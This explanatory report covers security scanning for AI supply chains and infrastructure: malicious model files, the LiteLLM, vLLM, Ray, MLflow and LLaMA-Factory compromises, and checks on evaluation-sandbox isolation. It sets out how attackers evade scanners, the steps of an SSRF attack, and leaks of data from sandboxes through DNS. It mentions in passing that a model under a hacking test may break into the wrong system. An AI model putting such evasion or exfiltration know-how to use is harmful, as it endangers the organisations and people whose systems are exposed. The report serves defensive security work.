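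Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, 23 ran but only did harmless things like printing a message, and most of the rest failed to run properly on the test machine. This partly explains its low score of 56%. Missing files that do nothing harmful during the test is still a real limit, because an attacker can write code that waits for a certain date or input. Ali and Case recommend combining their tool with ordinary scanners.

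DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on its language model. It missed no malicious files with the default model, but when Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of 92. Most of the missed files were simple demonstrations of an attack and did no real damage. A third language model classified every file correctly. An attacker might also hide text in a model file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack in a preliminary test of this method, which is encouraging but far from proof that the method can't work.

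### False alarms and rare attacks

Test sets contain far more malicious files than a normal download folder, which makes scanners look more useful than they are in practice. Ali and Case ran four ordinary scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, which the researchers checked by hand, finding eight that were malicious. The other 557 were false alarms, about 70 for every malicious model. That is a false-alarm rate of less than 6%, so even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly wrong warnings when attacks are rare.

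Qin and colleagues also found false alarms in Hugging Face's own labels. The site had marked 21 of the pickle files in their sample as "unsafe", but they inspected all 21 and found none malicious. A security team that spends weeks dismissing false warnings may also dismiss a real one, as Microsoft did with a warning about its storage link.

Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three sites in spring 2026, and confirmed that 41 were malicious, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only malicious models that ModelShield had found, so it can't show how many ModelShield missed. On the smaller set of 10,000 models, ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models.

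One of the 41 gave a remote attacker control of any machine that loaded it. It stayed online for three days without a warning from the site's scanners, and people downloaded it 108 times. It was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. Comparing the stated size with the actual size takes almost no computation, and here it would have raised suspicion immediately.

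Scanning time is unlikely to be a major obstacle. ModelShield takes a median of 12 seconds per model and can check nearly 5,000 models a day on one machine. PickleScan often finishes in under a tenth of a second. An organisation that downloads a few dozen models a week can easily run both on every one.

### How attackers get past the scanners

Attackers mostly evade scanners by exploiting differences between what the scanner reads and what the loading program does. They can swap a forbidden function for an equivalent that isn't on the scanner's list, or pack the file so that the loader can open it but the scanner can't. They can also damage the file so that the scanner stops early but the loader continues. Ali and Case tested 29 published variations of these tricks, and none of the four ordinary scanners caught them all. ModelShield caught all 29, because the tricks change how the attack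 is delivered but not what it does to the machine.

A scanner that fails to read a file should never report that the file is safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes tests in which two malicious models were uploaded to a model-sharing site in Skops, a format for traditional machine-learning models. None of the site's scanners supported Skops, yet both models were labelled "Safe". In the same tests, harmless models with a certain kind of custom layer were labelled "Unsafe". Any scanning system needs a separate result for files it could not check, and automatic approval should treat that result as a failure.

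Stored models also need rescanning when someone updates the scanner's lists. If the team records a hash of each file, it only has to scan each distinct file once and can apply the result to every copy.

### Where flagged models end up

A file scan shows that a model might be dangerous, but not whether anyone loads it or how. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* examines whether and how people use such models. It covers 16,977 models from a security company's database of flagged models on Hugging Face, as of January 2026. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names and looked for other models and public applications built on them.

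The team found roughly 21,000 references to the flagged models in public code, all of them to 3,757 (22.1%) of the models. The flagged models also appeared in 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face, and developers had used them to make at least 419 further models. One model for judging the mood of a text appeared in 449 repositories, and only four of the 24 models derived from it had moved to Safetensors.

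The team analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding test code, to see how developers use these models. The files contained 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its reported flaw, and the conditions for the flaw were present in 553 of them. Some loading functions offered no protection, and in 261 cases the developers had left an available protection unused or turned it off. The team found no code that checked where a model came from or whether someone had altered it.

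The study claims that scanning files alone is insufficient because the same pickle file can be harmless in a program that uses PyTorch's restricted mode and dangerous in one that doesn't. Scanning the loading code can show which case applies. This argument is convincing, and it also helps organisations rank their findings, because a flagged file that nobody loads can wait.

The large totals need more caution because "vulnerable" here means that a scanner flagged the model, and scanners raise many false alarms. The most widely reused flagged model in the study is YOLO11, an image-recognition model. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 file that three scanners had flagged and found that it used `getattr` for normal rebuilding. The model with the most code references is a test model from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automatic software tests. The study therefore shows that developers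 routinely load flagged models without protection, but not that thousands of programs are running malicious ones.

### When vLLM ignored the opt-out

Model repositories often include Python files that describe an unusual model design. The safetensors format does not protect against malicious code in these files, because they are separate from the weights. Many tools run them only if the user allows it through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Even a safe file format and careful settings can fail if the loading program has a flaw.

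OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), which carries the vLLM project's own advisory, describes a flaw in how vLLM handled this setting (CVE-2026-27893). The code for two model families, Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5, always switched the permission on when loading certain parts of a model, so it ran code from the repository even if the user had explicitly refused. An attacker who got someone to load a malicious repository could run commands on that person's server. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and affects versions from 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, which fixes it.

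vLLM's developers had already fixed two similar flaws, but each fix covered a different part of the program. In one of them, CVE-2025-66448, an attack involved two repositories, and the victim only had to load the first. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) notes that automated build jobs and developers' own machines were exposed as well as servers. Scanning only the repository that a user asked for would not cover the second one.

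A configuration check would have passed a server with CVE-2026-27893, because the setting was off. A version check catches the flaw easily, but the records could confuse a scanner's users. The flaw later received a second number, CVE-2026-4944, and the description in GCVE's *GHSA-G57C-WGQX-8WX7* (2026) names only version 0.14.1, so someone who relied on that description alone might think version 0.15.0 was safe.

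The urgency of the upgrade depends on what the server loads. A server that loads one reviewed model from internal storage is at much less risk than a research machine where people try new models from the internet every day. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026), CISA recorded no known exploitation on 27 March 2026. It judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack, but that a successful attack would give them total control.

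## Scanning code repositories and software dependencies

Static analysis checks the organisation's own programs in a code repository, and dependency scanning compares the outside packages they need with databases of known flaws. Secret scanning looks for passwords and keys, which are too often left in repositories by accident.

### Static analysis

Static analysis means examining source code without running it. The simplest tools search for risky lines, such as calls to Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. These searches are fast but raise many false alarms, because `eval` is harmless if no outsider can influence the text.

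Better tools check where the text comes from. They mark the places where outsiders' data enters the program, such as a web form, and the commands that would be dangerous with the wrong input. They then follow the data through variables and functions, and report any route by which it can reach one of those commands without the program making it safe first.

A language model can break this trail. In the LangChain flaw described earlier, LangChain sent a user's question to a model and ran the reply as Python code. An analyser may fail to connect the reply to the question and treat the reply as safe. Teams can add a rule that treats all model output as outside data. They should also check that the analyser can open notebooks, which store code in a different format from ordinary Python files.

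AI coding agents can do this kind of search too. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes using Claude Code to search LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, for features that run user input. The work led to two CVEs. One flaw let a logged-in user run code with full control of the server, and the other let anyone open a session with a made-up access token. A rule that flags dangerous commands would probably miss the second flaw, because the problem is a missing check. One successful search doesn't show how many false leads such an agent produces, so people still need to confirm what it finds.

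### Secret scanning

Many companies start their keys with a fixed prefix, which secret scanners can match with few false alarms, but passwords that people make up and keys from in-house systems often follow no known pattern.

To find some of these, scanners also test how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

**H = −Σ p log₂ p**

Here p is each distinct character's share of the string. Eight identical letters score 0, and the word "password" scores 2.75. A long random string of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) scores close to 4, and one drawn from 64 different characters can approach 6. The scanner flags strings that score above a chosen threshold.

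AI repositories contain many random-looking strings that aren't secret, such as the hashes of packages and model files. The test misses weak passwords such as "password", which don't look random. A team can exclude files that contain only hashes from the scan, but it should still scan old versions of files. Git, the usual system for tracking code changes, keeps old versions, so a key can remain available long after someone deletes it from the current one.

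The scanner tests whether a key still works by sending a harmless request, such as one for the account name, to the service that issued it. If the service accepts the key, cancelling it is urgent.

Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on 27 May 2026 a settings file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal platform. LiteLLM's developers soon noticed, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for cancellation. But nobody cancelled the master key, and an attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the exposure.

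A daily test of every leaked key would have shown that this one still worked. An off-the-shelf scanner might not have been able to test it, because the key belonged to LiteLLM's own platform and the scanner would have needed the platform's address. Organisations should write tests for the keys of their own systems, and close a finding only when the system rejects the key. A failed connection doesn't show that the key has stopped working, because the server may just be switched off.

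### How dependency matching works

Dependency scanning is mostly a lookup, in three steps:

1. **Resolve the dependency tree.** The scanner lists the packages the project asks for, then the packages those need, and so on, with the exact version of each.
2. **Compare versions.** For each package, it finds the vulnerability records with that name and checks whether the installed version falls in an affected range.
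3. **Check reachability.** Some scanners then look for a chain of function calls from the project's own code to the flawed function.

A project often specifies a range of versions for a dependency, such as 1.80 or later. The installer picks a version compatible with every package in the dependency tree, and it may pick a newer one the next time it runs. To identify the installed versions, the scanner therefore needs either the lock file, which records exact versions and hashes, or the finished container image.

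In the second step, a version is affected if:

**introduced ≤ installed version < fixed**

Some vulnerability records give the last affected version instead of the first fixed one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), for example, lists LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 through 1.82.8 as affected. Scanners have to compare each part of a version number numerically, because alphabetical order would put 1.82.10 before 1.82.9.

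Reachability analysis can greatly shorten the list of findings, but it needs a vulnerability record that names the flawed function, and many records give only versions. Python programs also often choose which code to load at run time, and an analyser that reads only the source can miss these connections.

### A worked example with vLLM

CVE-2026-27893, the vLLM flaw from the previous section, is in the loading code for Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5 models in vLLM versions from 0.10.1 until 0.18.0. If a team installs an evaluation package that needs vLLM, the installer might pick version 0.17.0. The scanner would find vLLM in the dependency tree, even though the team never asked for it by name, and report the flaw because 0.17.0 is in the affected range.

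If the team's program only ever loads one reviewed model from a different family, the flawed code never runs and the warning is a false alarm in practice. Reading the program may not be enough to confirm this, because vLLM chooses its loading code based on the model's own settings file. The team also has to know which models the program loads, and the flaw would matter if somebody later used it to load a Kimi model. Upgrading vLLM is usually less work than proving that nobody will load one.

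Suppose that, before upgrading to 0.18.0, an engineer copied vLLM's Kimi loading file into the team's repository to make a small change. The scanner finds version 0.18.0 in the tree and reports no problem, but the copied file still has the flaw. The scanner can't look up the copied file because it has no package name or version.

Compiling code can also hide it from a scanner. If the team builds an old copy of llama.cpp, an inference program written in C++, into another program, a scanner may detect only one large file with an unfamiliar name. Some tools compare files or pieces of compiled code with fingerprints of known open-source code. They can find exact copies, but edits and different compiler settings make matching harder. It is more reliable to have the build tool record what it includes in a bill of materials.

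### What the National Vulnerability Database adds

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, a process NIST calls enrichment. The lists identify products by CPE, a standard naming scheme that Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as covering hardware, operating systems and applications. Without a standard name, a scanner has to infer whether two differently written names refer to the same product.

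NIST used to aim to enrich every CVE. On 15 April 2026 it gave up that aim, and NIST (2026) explained that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up. It now gives priority to CVEs that meet at least one of three criteria, which The Hacker News (2026) sets out:

- The vulnerability is in CISA's KEV catalog.
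- The US federal government uses the software.
- The software is "critical" under a 2021 presidential order, for example because it runs with special privileges or controls access to data.

NIST still lists all other CVEs, but marks them "Not Scheduled". It gave the same label to the backlog of unenriched CVEs published in the database before 1 March 2026, none of which were in the KEV catalog. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular CVE, though it promises to act only as resources allow. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already given one.

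The figure of 42,000 overstates NIST's coverage of new CVEs. The security firm VulnCheck estimated that NIST had enriched only about 14,000 of the CVEs with 2025 identifiers, or 32%. Trend Micro (2026) cites a different estimate, 28%. Much of NIST's work in 2025 therefore probably went to older records.

Missing data most affects scanners that depend on CPE identifiers. If a vulnerability record has no product list, the scanner has nothing to match and may report a vulnerable machine as clean. This mainly affects network probes and checks on commercial software and devices, which have no entry in a package system. A severity filter that blocks software with flaws scored 7 or higher may also let a flaw through if nobody has scored it. VulnCheck counted about 10,000 CVEs from 2025 without a score. Scanners should report missing data separately instead of treating it as a low score.

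Scanning open-source packages depends less on NIST because OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives package names and version ranges that a scanner can use directly. OSV records also link the different ID numbers that one flaw may have, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) links to related records from Linux distributions. CISA adds notes on exploitation to CVE records, as it did for the vLLM flaw. AI teams can also search AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, but they will get most of their version matches from ordinary package databases.

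NIST is trying to modernise the NVD. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that NIST was asking the public for advice, and *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) gave the deadline as 13 October. An organisation that relies only on the NVD should add a package database now, whatever NIST decides.

### How many CVEs there are

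CVE.ICU's count of CVE records for 2026 had reached about 100,000 by mid-November, after the pace rose sharply in autumn. Zero Day Clock, a site that counts records by the CVE Program's publication dates, had 57,883 for the first eight months, or about 7,200 a month. If the two sites count in a similar way, the rate since then has been about 16,000 a month. The total is already far above a mid-year forecast of around 66,000 for the whole year.

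The number in a CVE's name doesn't show how many CVEs came before it, because the organisations that assign CVEs reserve numbers in advance and don't use all of them. CVE-2026-33634, for example, appeared on 23 March, when an average pace would have produced only about 20,000 records for the year.

CVE publication dates are also unreliable. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that MITRE plans to retire the old system that causes the errors in 2027. Until then, anyone measuring how quickly new flaws reach a scanner should record when the scanner's own data changed.

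The number of vulnerability records can increase without software getting worse. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws, according to Cornelißen. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations can now assign numbers to vulnerabilities. Trend Micro says the Linux kernel's developers give a number to nearly every bug fix, even if nobody has shown that the bug affects security. The extra records still give scanning teams more matches to sort.

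### Vulnerable and malicious packages

A vulnerable package contains a mistake, while a malicious one contains code that someone wrote to do harm. Scanners can look up both by version, but the two kinds of package need different responses.

| | Vulnerable package | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| What causes harm | An attacker reaches the flaw | Installing or running the package |
| Affected versions | Often many, over months or years | Often one or two, for a few hours |
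| Value of a reachability check | Can show that a fix is less urgent | Little, because the code may start by itself |
| Response | Upgrade | Remove it, replace every exposed key and look for a backdoor |

Malicious packages don't always get a CVE number. OSV lists the two malicious LiteLLM versions under MAL-2026-2144, according to Openwall (2026), so a scanner that checks only CVEs could miss them.

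The danger from a compromised package also depends on how its harmful code starts. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the `mistralai` package that ran when a program imported it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was safe because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the package. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a worse case, LiteLLM 1.82.8, which contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even if no program uses LiteLLM. A reachability check on the team's code would have missed this threat.

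### How a scanner helped attackers reach LiteLLM

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026, one of the best-documented compromises of a widely used AI package, began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that many projects run automatically when they build software. Attackers first broke into Trivy in late February. Its developers then replaced their passwords and keys, but not all at once, and AVID notes that an attacker could have used a key that still worked to steal the new ones.

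On 19 March, an attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. According to GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), the attacker also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. Projects that used one of these labels to get an old, trusted version therefore got code that stole their credentials. The malicious Trivy version was available for about three hours and the altered labels for about twelve.

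LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system as a security check, and its developers believe the attacker got in through Trivy. PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, traces the attack to a stolen publishing token in its *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March, the attacker used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attacker. The public source code was clean, so even a perfect scan of LiteLLM's repository would have missed the attack.

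PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions before it blocked them, two hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's time is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one automated build system can download a package many times. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a figure for exposed organisations, but it appears in an AI-generated summary, which is weaker evidence than PyPI's logs.

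CISA added the malicious Trivy versions to its KEV catalog, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) shows, and gave federal agencies a deadline of 9 April. By then, the malicious LiteLLM versions had been gone for over two weeks. A fast database update can help find victims but can't undo a theft that happened during installation.

### The second LiteLLM attack

The key that LiteLLM's developers forgot to cancel led to another malicious release in October, this time without involving a scanner. The key gave the attacker access to a platform that held an access token for the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. With that token, the attacker could reach every repository, and then stole tokens from two engineers.

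The attacker then changed the release system to fetch code from a lookalike repository. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The developers had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, so the attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have switched the rule off anyway.

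A compromised release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that an outside researcher warned about the release at 12:06 and that PyPI blocked it at 13:23. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found that its malicious code ran every time Python started, as version 1.82.8's had in March.

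LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system built and signed the October release. A signature proves which system published a package, but an attacker may control that system. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which gives attackers one less thing to steal but probably wouldn't have prevented this attack.

### Reducing the risk from new releases

PyPI recommends waiting for a set period, such as three days, before installing any new release. PyPI blocked both sets of malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours, so a three-day wait would have kept them out. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with vulnerability scanning and letting urgent fixes through. Update tools such as Dependabot already make that exception by default.

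Lock files also help, because they stop an installer from silently installing the newest version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version at the time of the March attack. LiteLLM's official container image used a fixed version and was unaffected. A lock file only protects a team until the team next updates its dependencies, so the waiting period should apply to updates as well.

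Teams should treat the scanner like any other dependency. They should specify its add-ons by hash instead of by a label that someone can move to different code, and run the scanner where it can read the code without access to publishing keys. Trivy, for example, could have checked LiteLLM for flaws without permission to publish it.

After an attack, scanning current machines isn't enough, because a build machine may have installed the malicious version, had its keys stolen and shut down ten minutes later. LiteLLM shared scripts that search old build logs for the two March versions. If a log shows that a build installed one of them, the team has to replace every key the build machine could reach, even if every current machine passes its scan.

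## Scanning training and testing systems

A dependency scan shows which version of a training tool is on a machine, but not whether strangers can use it. This matters a lot on a training cluster because many of the tools exist to run whatever code their users submit.

| Part of the cluster | What it does | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes | Assigns jobs to machines | Who can submit jobs or start containers with administrator rights |
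| Distributed-computing framework, such as Ray | Splits a program across many machines | Whether it accepts a request without a login |
| Experiment tracker, such as MLflow | Records the settings, results and models of each run | Its version, its login and what its cloud account can read |
| Notebook server, such as Jupyter | Lets researchers run code from a browser | Every port it might use, and whether it requires a password or token |
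| Fine-tuning interface, such as LLaMA-Factory | Starts training jobs from a web form | Its version, the PyTorch version and where it can fetch files |
| GPU drivers and container tools | Give containers access to the processors | Versions on the host machine, read by an agent |

All the containers on a machine share its GPU driver, so a flaw in the driver can let one user's job interfere with another's. The agent should compare the installed driver with the one in use, because an update may not take effect until someone restarts the machine.

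Notebooks are harder to keep track of because researchers start them as needed. Jupyter normally uses port 8888 and tries the next port numbers if that one is busy, so a scan of 8888 alone can miss a second notebook on the same machine. The scanner can request each server's list of running sessions without a token. If the server returns the list, anyone who can reach it can probably run code with the researcher's files and keys.

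Tools like these are often left open to the internet. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, call this predictable because developers of AI software assume a trusted network and leave isolation to whoever installs it. Ray is one of their examples.

### Why Ray's maker disputed the CVE

Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard, normally on port 8265, can submit a job containing any command. For years Ray had no login to restrict this. The missing login was listed as CVE-2023-48022 in November 2023 and has a severity score of 9.8.

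Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed the CVE. Ray is designed to run code that people send it, and Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) places the security boundary outside the cluster. On this view, the cluster's owner has to keep strangers out, and the missing login is neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Anyscale also worried that users would trust a login too much and neglect network security, but it promised to add a login later as an extra layer of defence.

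The argument is reasonable for a cluster on a closed network, but many people weren't running Ray that way. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* describes public deployment templates that could expose the dashboard to the internet by default. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not heard of the job interface.

Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters. They mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs and could read database passwords, private keys and access tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. On some clusters they could have altered models during training. The earliest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE appeared, so a network probe for open dashboards could have caught it in time but matching against CVEs could not.

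The number of clusters at risk is unclear. Oligo wrote of thousands of exposed servers, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts that same month. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) put the number of exposed servers above 230,000, but some of them are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also describe a second wave of attacks, in which attackers used Ray's scheduling to run their code on every machine in a cluster. The attackers limited their miners to about 60% of the processors to avoid notice. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use. A team that finds an open dashboard should therefore check the GPU driver's readings and search the job history for commands that nobody recognises.

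### How the dispute affected scanners

The CVE Program marks a record "disputed" without deciding who is right. Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed records, and that OSV did not list the Ray flaw in early 2024.

OSV now has two records of the vulnerability, and they disagree about which versions it affects. OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023), which comes from GitHub, covers every version up to 2.49.2, and GitHub only reviewed it in September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists two versions.

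| Ray version | GitHub's record | CVE-based record | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8.0 | Affected | Affected | None |
| 2.40.0 | Affected | Not listed | None |
| 2.51.0 | Not listed | Not listed | None |
| 2.52.0 | Not listed | Not listed | Available, off by default |

A scanner that relies on either record will pass version 2.51.0, which has no login, and version 2.52.0 with the login switched off. In November 2025, the security firm VulnCheck tried to close that gap by giving the insecure default its own CVE number. The number lasted less than a week, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). MITRE had it withdrawn on the grounds that the default was consistent with the vendor's security model, and later added that the new number conflicted with the existing CVE.

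### What has changed in Ray

Ray 2.52.0 added a login that requires every machine and user of a cluster to share the same secret token. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns this login on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters.

Even on these versions, a Ray cluster may run without a login. According to Ray's release documentation for the 2.59 behaviour, if someone starts a cluster's main machine by hand and no token exists, the cluster still starts without a login and only logs a warning. From 2.61, it won't start unless the owner has deliberately turned the login off. Tokens never expire, and Ray stores them in a plain-text file in the user's home directory. The scan should check who can read that file, especially where machines share home directories.

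The most direct check is to request the list of jobs without a token from a machine outside the cluster. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* offers a tool that runs on a cluster machine, lists the ports Ray is using and has an outside server try to connect to them. The tool can miss an open port if the firewall maps it to a different external port number. Its warnings aren't conclusive either, because it doesn't check which program is using the port or whether that program requires a login.

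An outside probe also misses a second Ray flaw, which affects developers' machines. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes a DNS rebinding attack that works through Firefox or Safari. A developer opens a malicious web page, and the attacker then changes the page's domain name to point to the developer's machine. The browser still treats this as the same website, so it lets the page send commands to Ray. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 17 August 2026.

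Ray 2.52.0 fixes CVE-2025-62593, so a version check works if the scanner can find Ray. Scanners may miss it because, as Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* notes, people often install Ray as a Python package inside an AI environment, which an inventory of ordinary applications may not cover. Anyscale's *Ray CVE-2025-62593 KEV* also recommends turning on token authentication, since a malicious page can't read or guess a token.

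### The MLflow attack of August 2026

MLflow's tracking server can send a message to a chosen web address when something changes, for example when someone registers a new model. Such an address is a webhook. MLflow also has a function for testing webhooks, and by default anyone who could reach the server could use it. The record in MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) shows how this became a way into the internal network:

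1. The attacker asks MLflow to test a webhook at an ordinary public address.
2. MLflow checks the address and accepts it.
3. The attacker's server replies with a redirect to an internal address, and MLflow follows it without a second check.
4. MLflow returns the internal system's answer to the attacker.

The attacker can also skip the redirect and change where the domain name points between the check and the delivery, much as in the Ray browser attack.

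The usual target was the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine can get temporary credentials. An attacker on the internet can't reach the service directly, but can reach it through MLflow's server. With those credentials, the attacker can do whatever the server's cloud account allows, including reading the checkpoints if the account can read the bucket that holds them.

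The MLflow flaw became public on 2 August 2026 but had no CVE number until 17 August, according to Cyber Daily. Attacks began within hours of the number being assigned. A team that relied on CVE matching would have had no warning for the first 15 days, then only hours to respond before the attacks began. Tenable's *MLflow < 3.15.0 SSRF (CVE-2026-64849)* (2026) shows that one commercial scanner had a test for the flaw by 24 August, a week after the attacks started.

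Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* lists all earlier versions as affected, whereas Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* starts the range at 3.3.0. Rapid7 adds that if MLflow's built-in login is on, an attacker needs a valid account, so a scan should report the login setting next to the version. It should also check the server's cloud permissions and whether the metadata service accepts simple requests. Amazon's cloud, for instance, can require an extra step that a redirected webhook probably couldn't complete.

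Upgrading doesn't revoke credentials an attacker has already taken. If an affected server was reachable without a login, the team should search its logs for webhook tests and replace the credentials the server could access.

### LLaMA-Factory's adapter path

LLaMA-Factory lets people fine-tune a language model (train it further on new data) by filling in a web form. One field takes the location of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves. In versions up to 0.9.3, an attacker could use this field to execute code remotely (CVE-2025-53002).

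CIRCL's *GHSA-xj56-p8mm-qmxj* describes how the form passes the location to the training program, which downloads a file called `value_head.bin` from Hugging Face and loads it with PyTorch. The program did not use PyTorch's weights-only mode, so a malicious pickle file could run commands on the training machine. The training job may look normal to the person who started it.

Anyscale's defence of Ray would not work for LLaMA-Factory. Ray is meant to let its users run any code, but LLaMA-Factory's form is only meant to let them choose settings for a training job. The flaw therefore gives the form's users powers they were not meant to have. It also endangers an honest user who pastes in the name of a malicious adapter.

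The scanner has to check the versions of both LLaMA-Factory and PyTorch. Debian's *CVE-2025-53002* lists LLaMA-Factory 0.9.4 as the fix. But LLaMA-Factory accepted any PyTorch version from 2.0.0, and weights-only mode was off by default before 2.6.0. The mode also had a flaw in those versions, as the earlier vLLM case showed. A machine with LLaMA-Factory 0.9.4 and PyTorch 2.5 may therefore still be at risk, but a scanner that checks only LLaMA-Factory would pass it.

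Scanning the organisation's stored models would not catch the malicious file, because it arrives from the internet when the job starts. Restricting the form to adapters from an internal, scanned store would block the file, though researchers would find it somewhat less convenient. Other fine-tuning tools need the same check. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar flaw in one of them, ms-swift.

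### Why testing systems need scanning too

Evaluation machines often hold a new model months before its release, along with the test questions and results, but teams sometimes treat these machines as temporary and therefore unimportant.

Training and testing systems also run code that nobody has reviewed. In a coding test, the model writes a program and the machine runs it to see if it works. In a hacking test, the model tries to break into a system, and it may break into the wrong one. The tests often come from public repositories that have their own dependencies.

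Most teams run this code in a sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine that limits what the code can access. The sandbox depends on network rules, and one wrong rule can connect it to the company's systems or the internet.

### Checking the isolation

An ordinary vulnerability scan covers only part of what keeps a sandbox closed.

| What to check | How | Part of a vulnerability scan? |
|---|---|---|
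| Flaws in the container software, operating system and GPU driver | Compare versions with a database | Yes |
| The container's rights | Look for administrator rights, shared host folders and access to the container software's controls | Only with configuration checks |
| Keys inside the sandbox | Search its files and environment variables | Only with secret scanning |
| Internet access | From inside, try to reach an outside test server over both IPv4 and IPv6 | No |
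| Name lookups | From inside, look up a made-up name under a domain the team owns, and see if the query arrives | No |
| Internal services | From inside, try the metadata service, scheduler, tracker and storage | No |
| Permitted exits | Try to reach a forbidden site through each allowed proxy or package mirror | No |
| Clean-up | Leave a harmless file during one test and look for it in the next | No |

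Most of the last five checks test which connections can get out of a machine, whereas a network probe usually tests which can get in. They have to run inside the sandbox, with the same image, account and network as the real evaluation. They are also worth running from a machine with internet access, because a broken test gives the same result as a closed network.

A sandbox that can't open any outside connection may still leak data through name lookups, which are easy to overlook. If it can query the company's name server, and that server forwards queries to the internet, a program in the sandbox can send out data by hiding it in the names it looks up. The ShadowRay attackers used such lookups to learn which servers had run their commands.

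Teams should repeat these checks before each series of evaluations and after any change to the network. The checks cover only the routes someone thought to try, so teams also need a log of outgoing traffic.

The safest arrangement is a sandbox with no network access. The program that queries the model can stay outside the sandbox and pass commands in. Some evaluations need the web, and for those a list of permitted sites gives weaker protection than it appears to, because a rule that lets a model read a website will often also let it submit the site's forms. A saved copy of the site avoids this but may make the test less realistic.

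### Scanning and patching during a long training run

The machines in a long training run keep their original packages until someone stops the run, and stopping it for every patch would be expensive.

Scanning is the easier half of the problem. The team can match new CVEs against the software records it made when the run started. It can also run full scans on an idle machine that has the same image and settings as the machines in use. Neither method detects changes on the machines in use, so those still need a light check for open ports, new accounts and unfamiliar programs.

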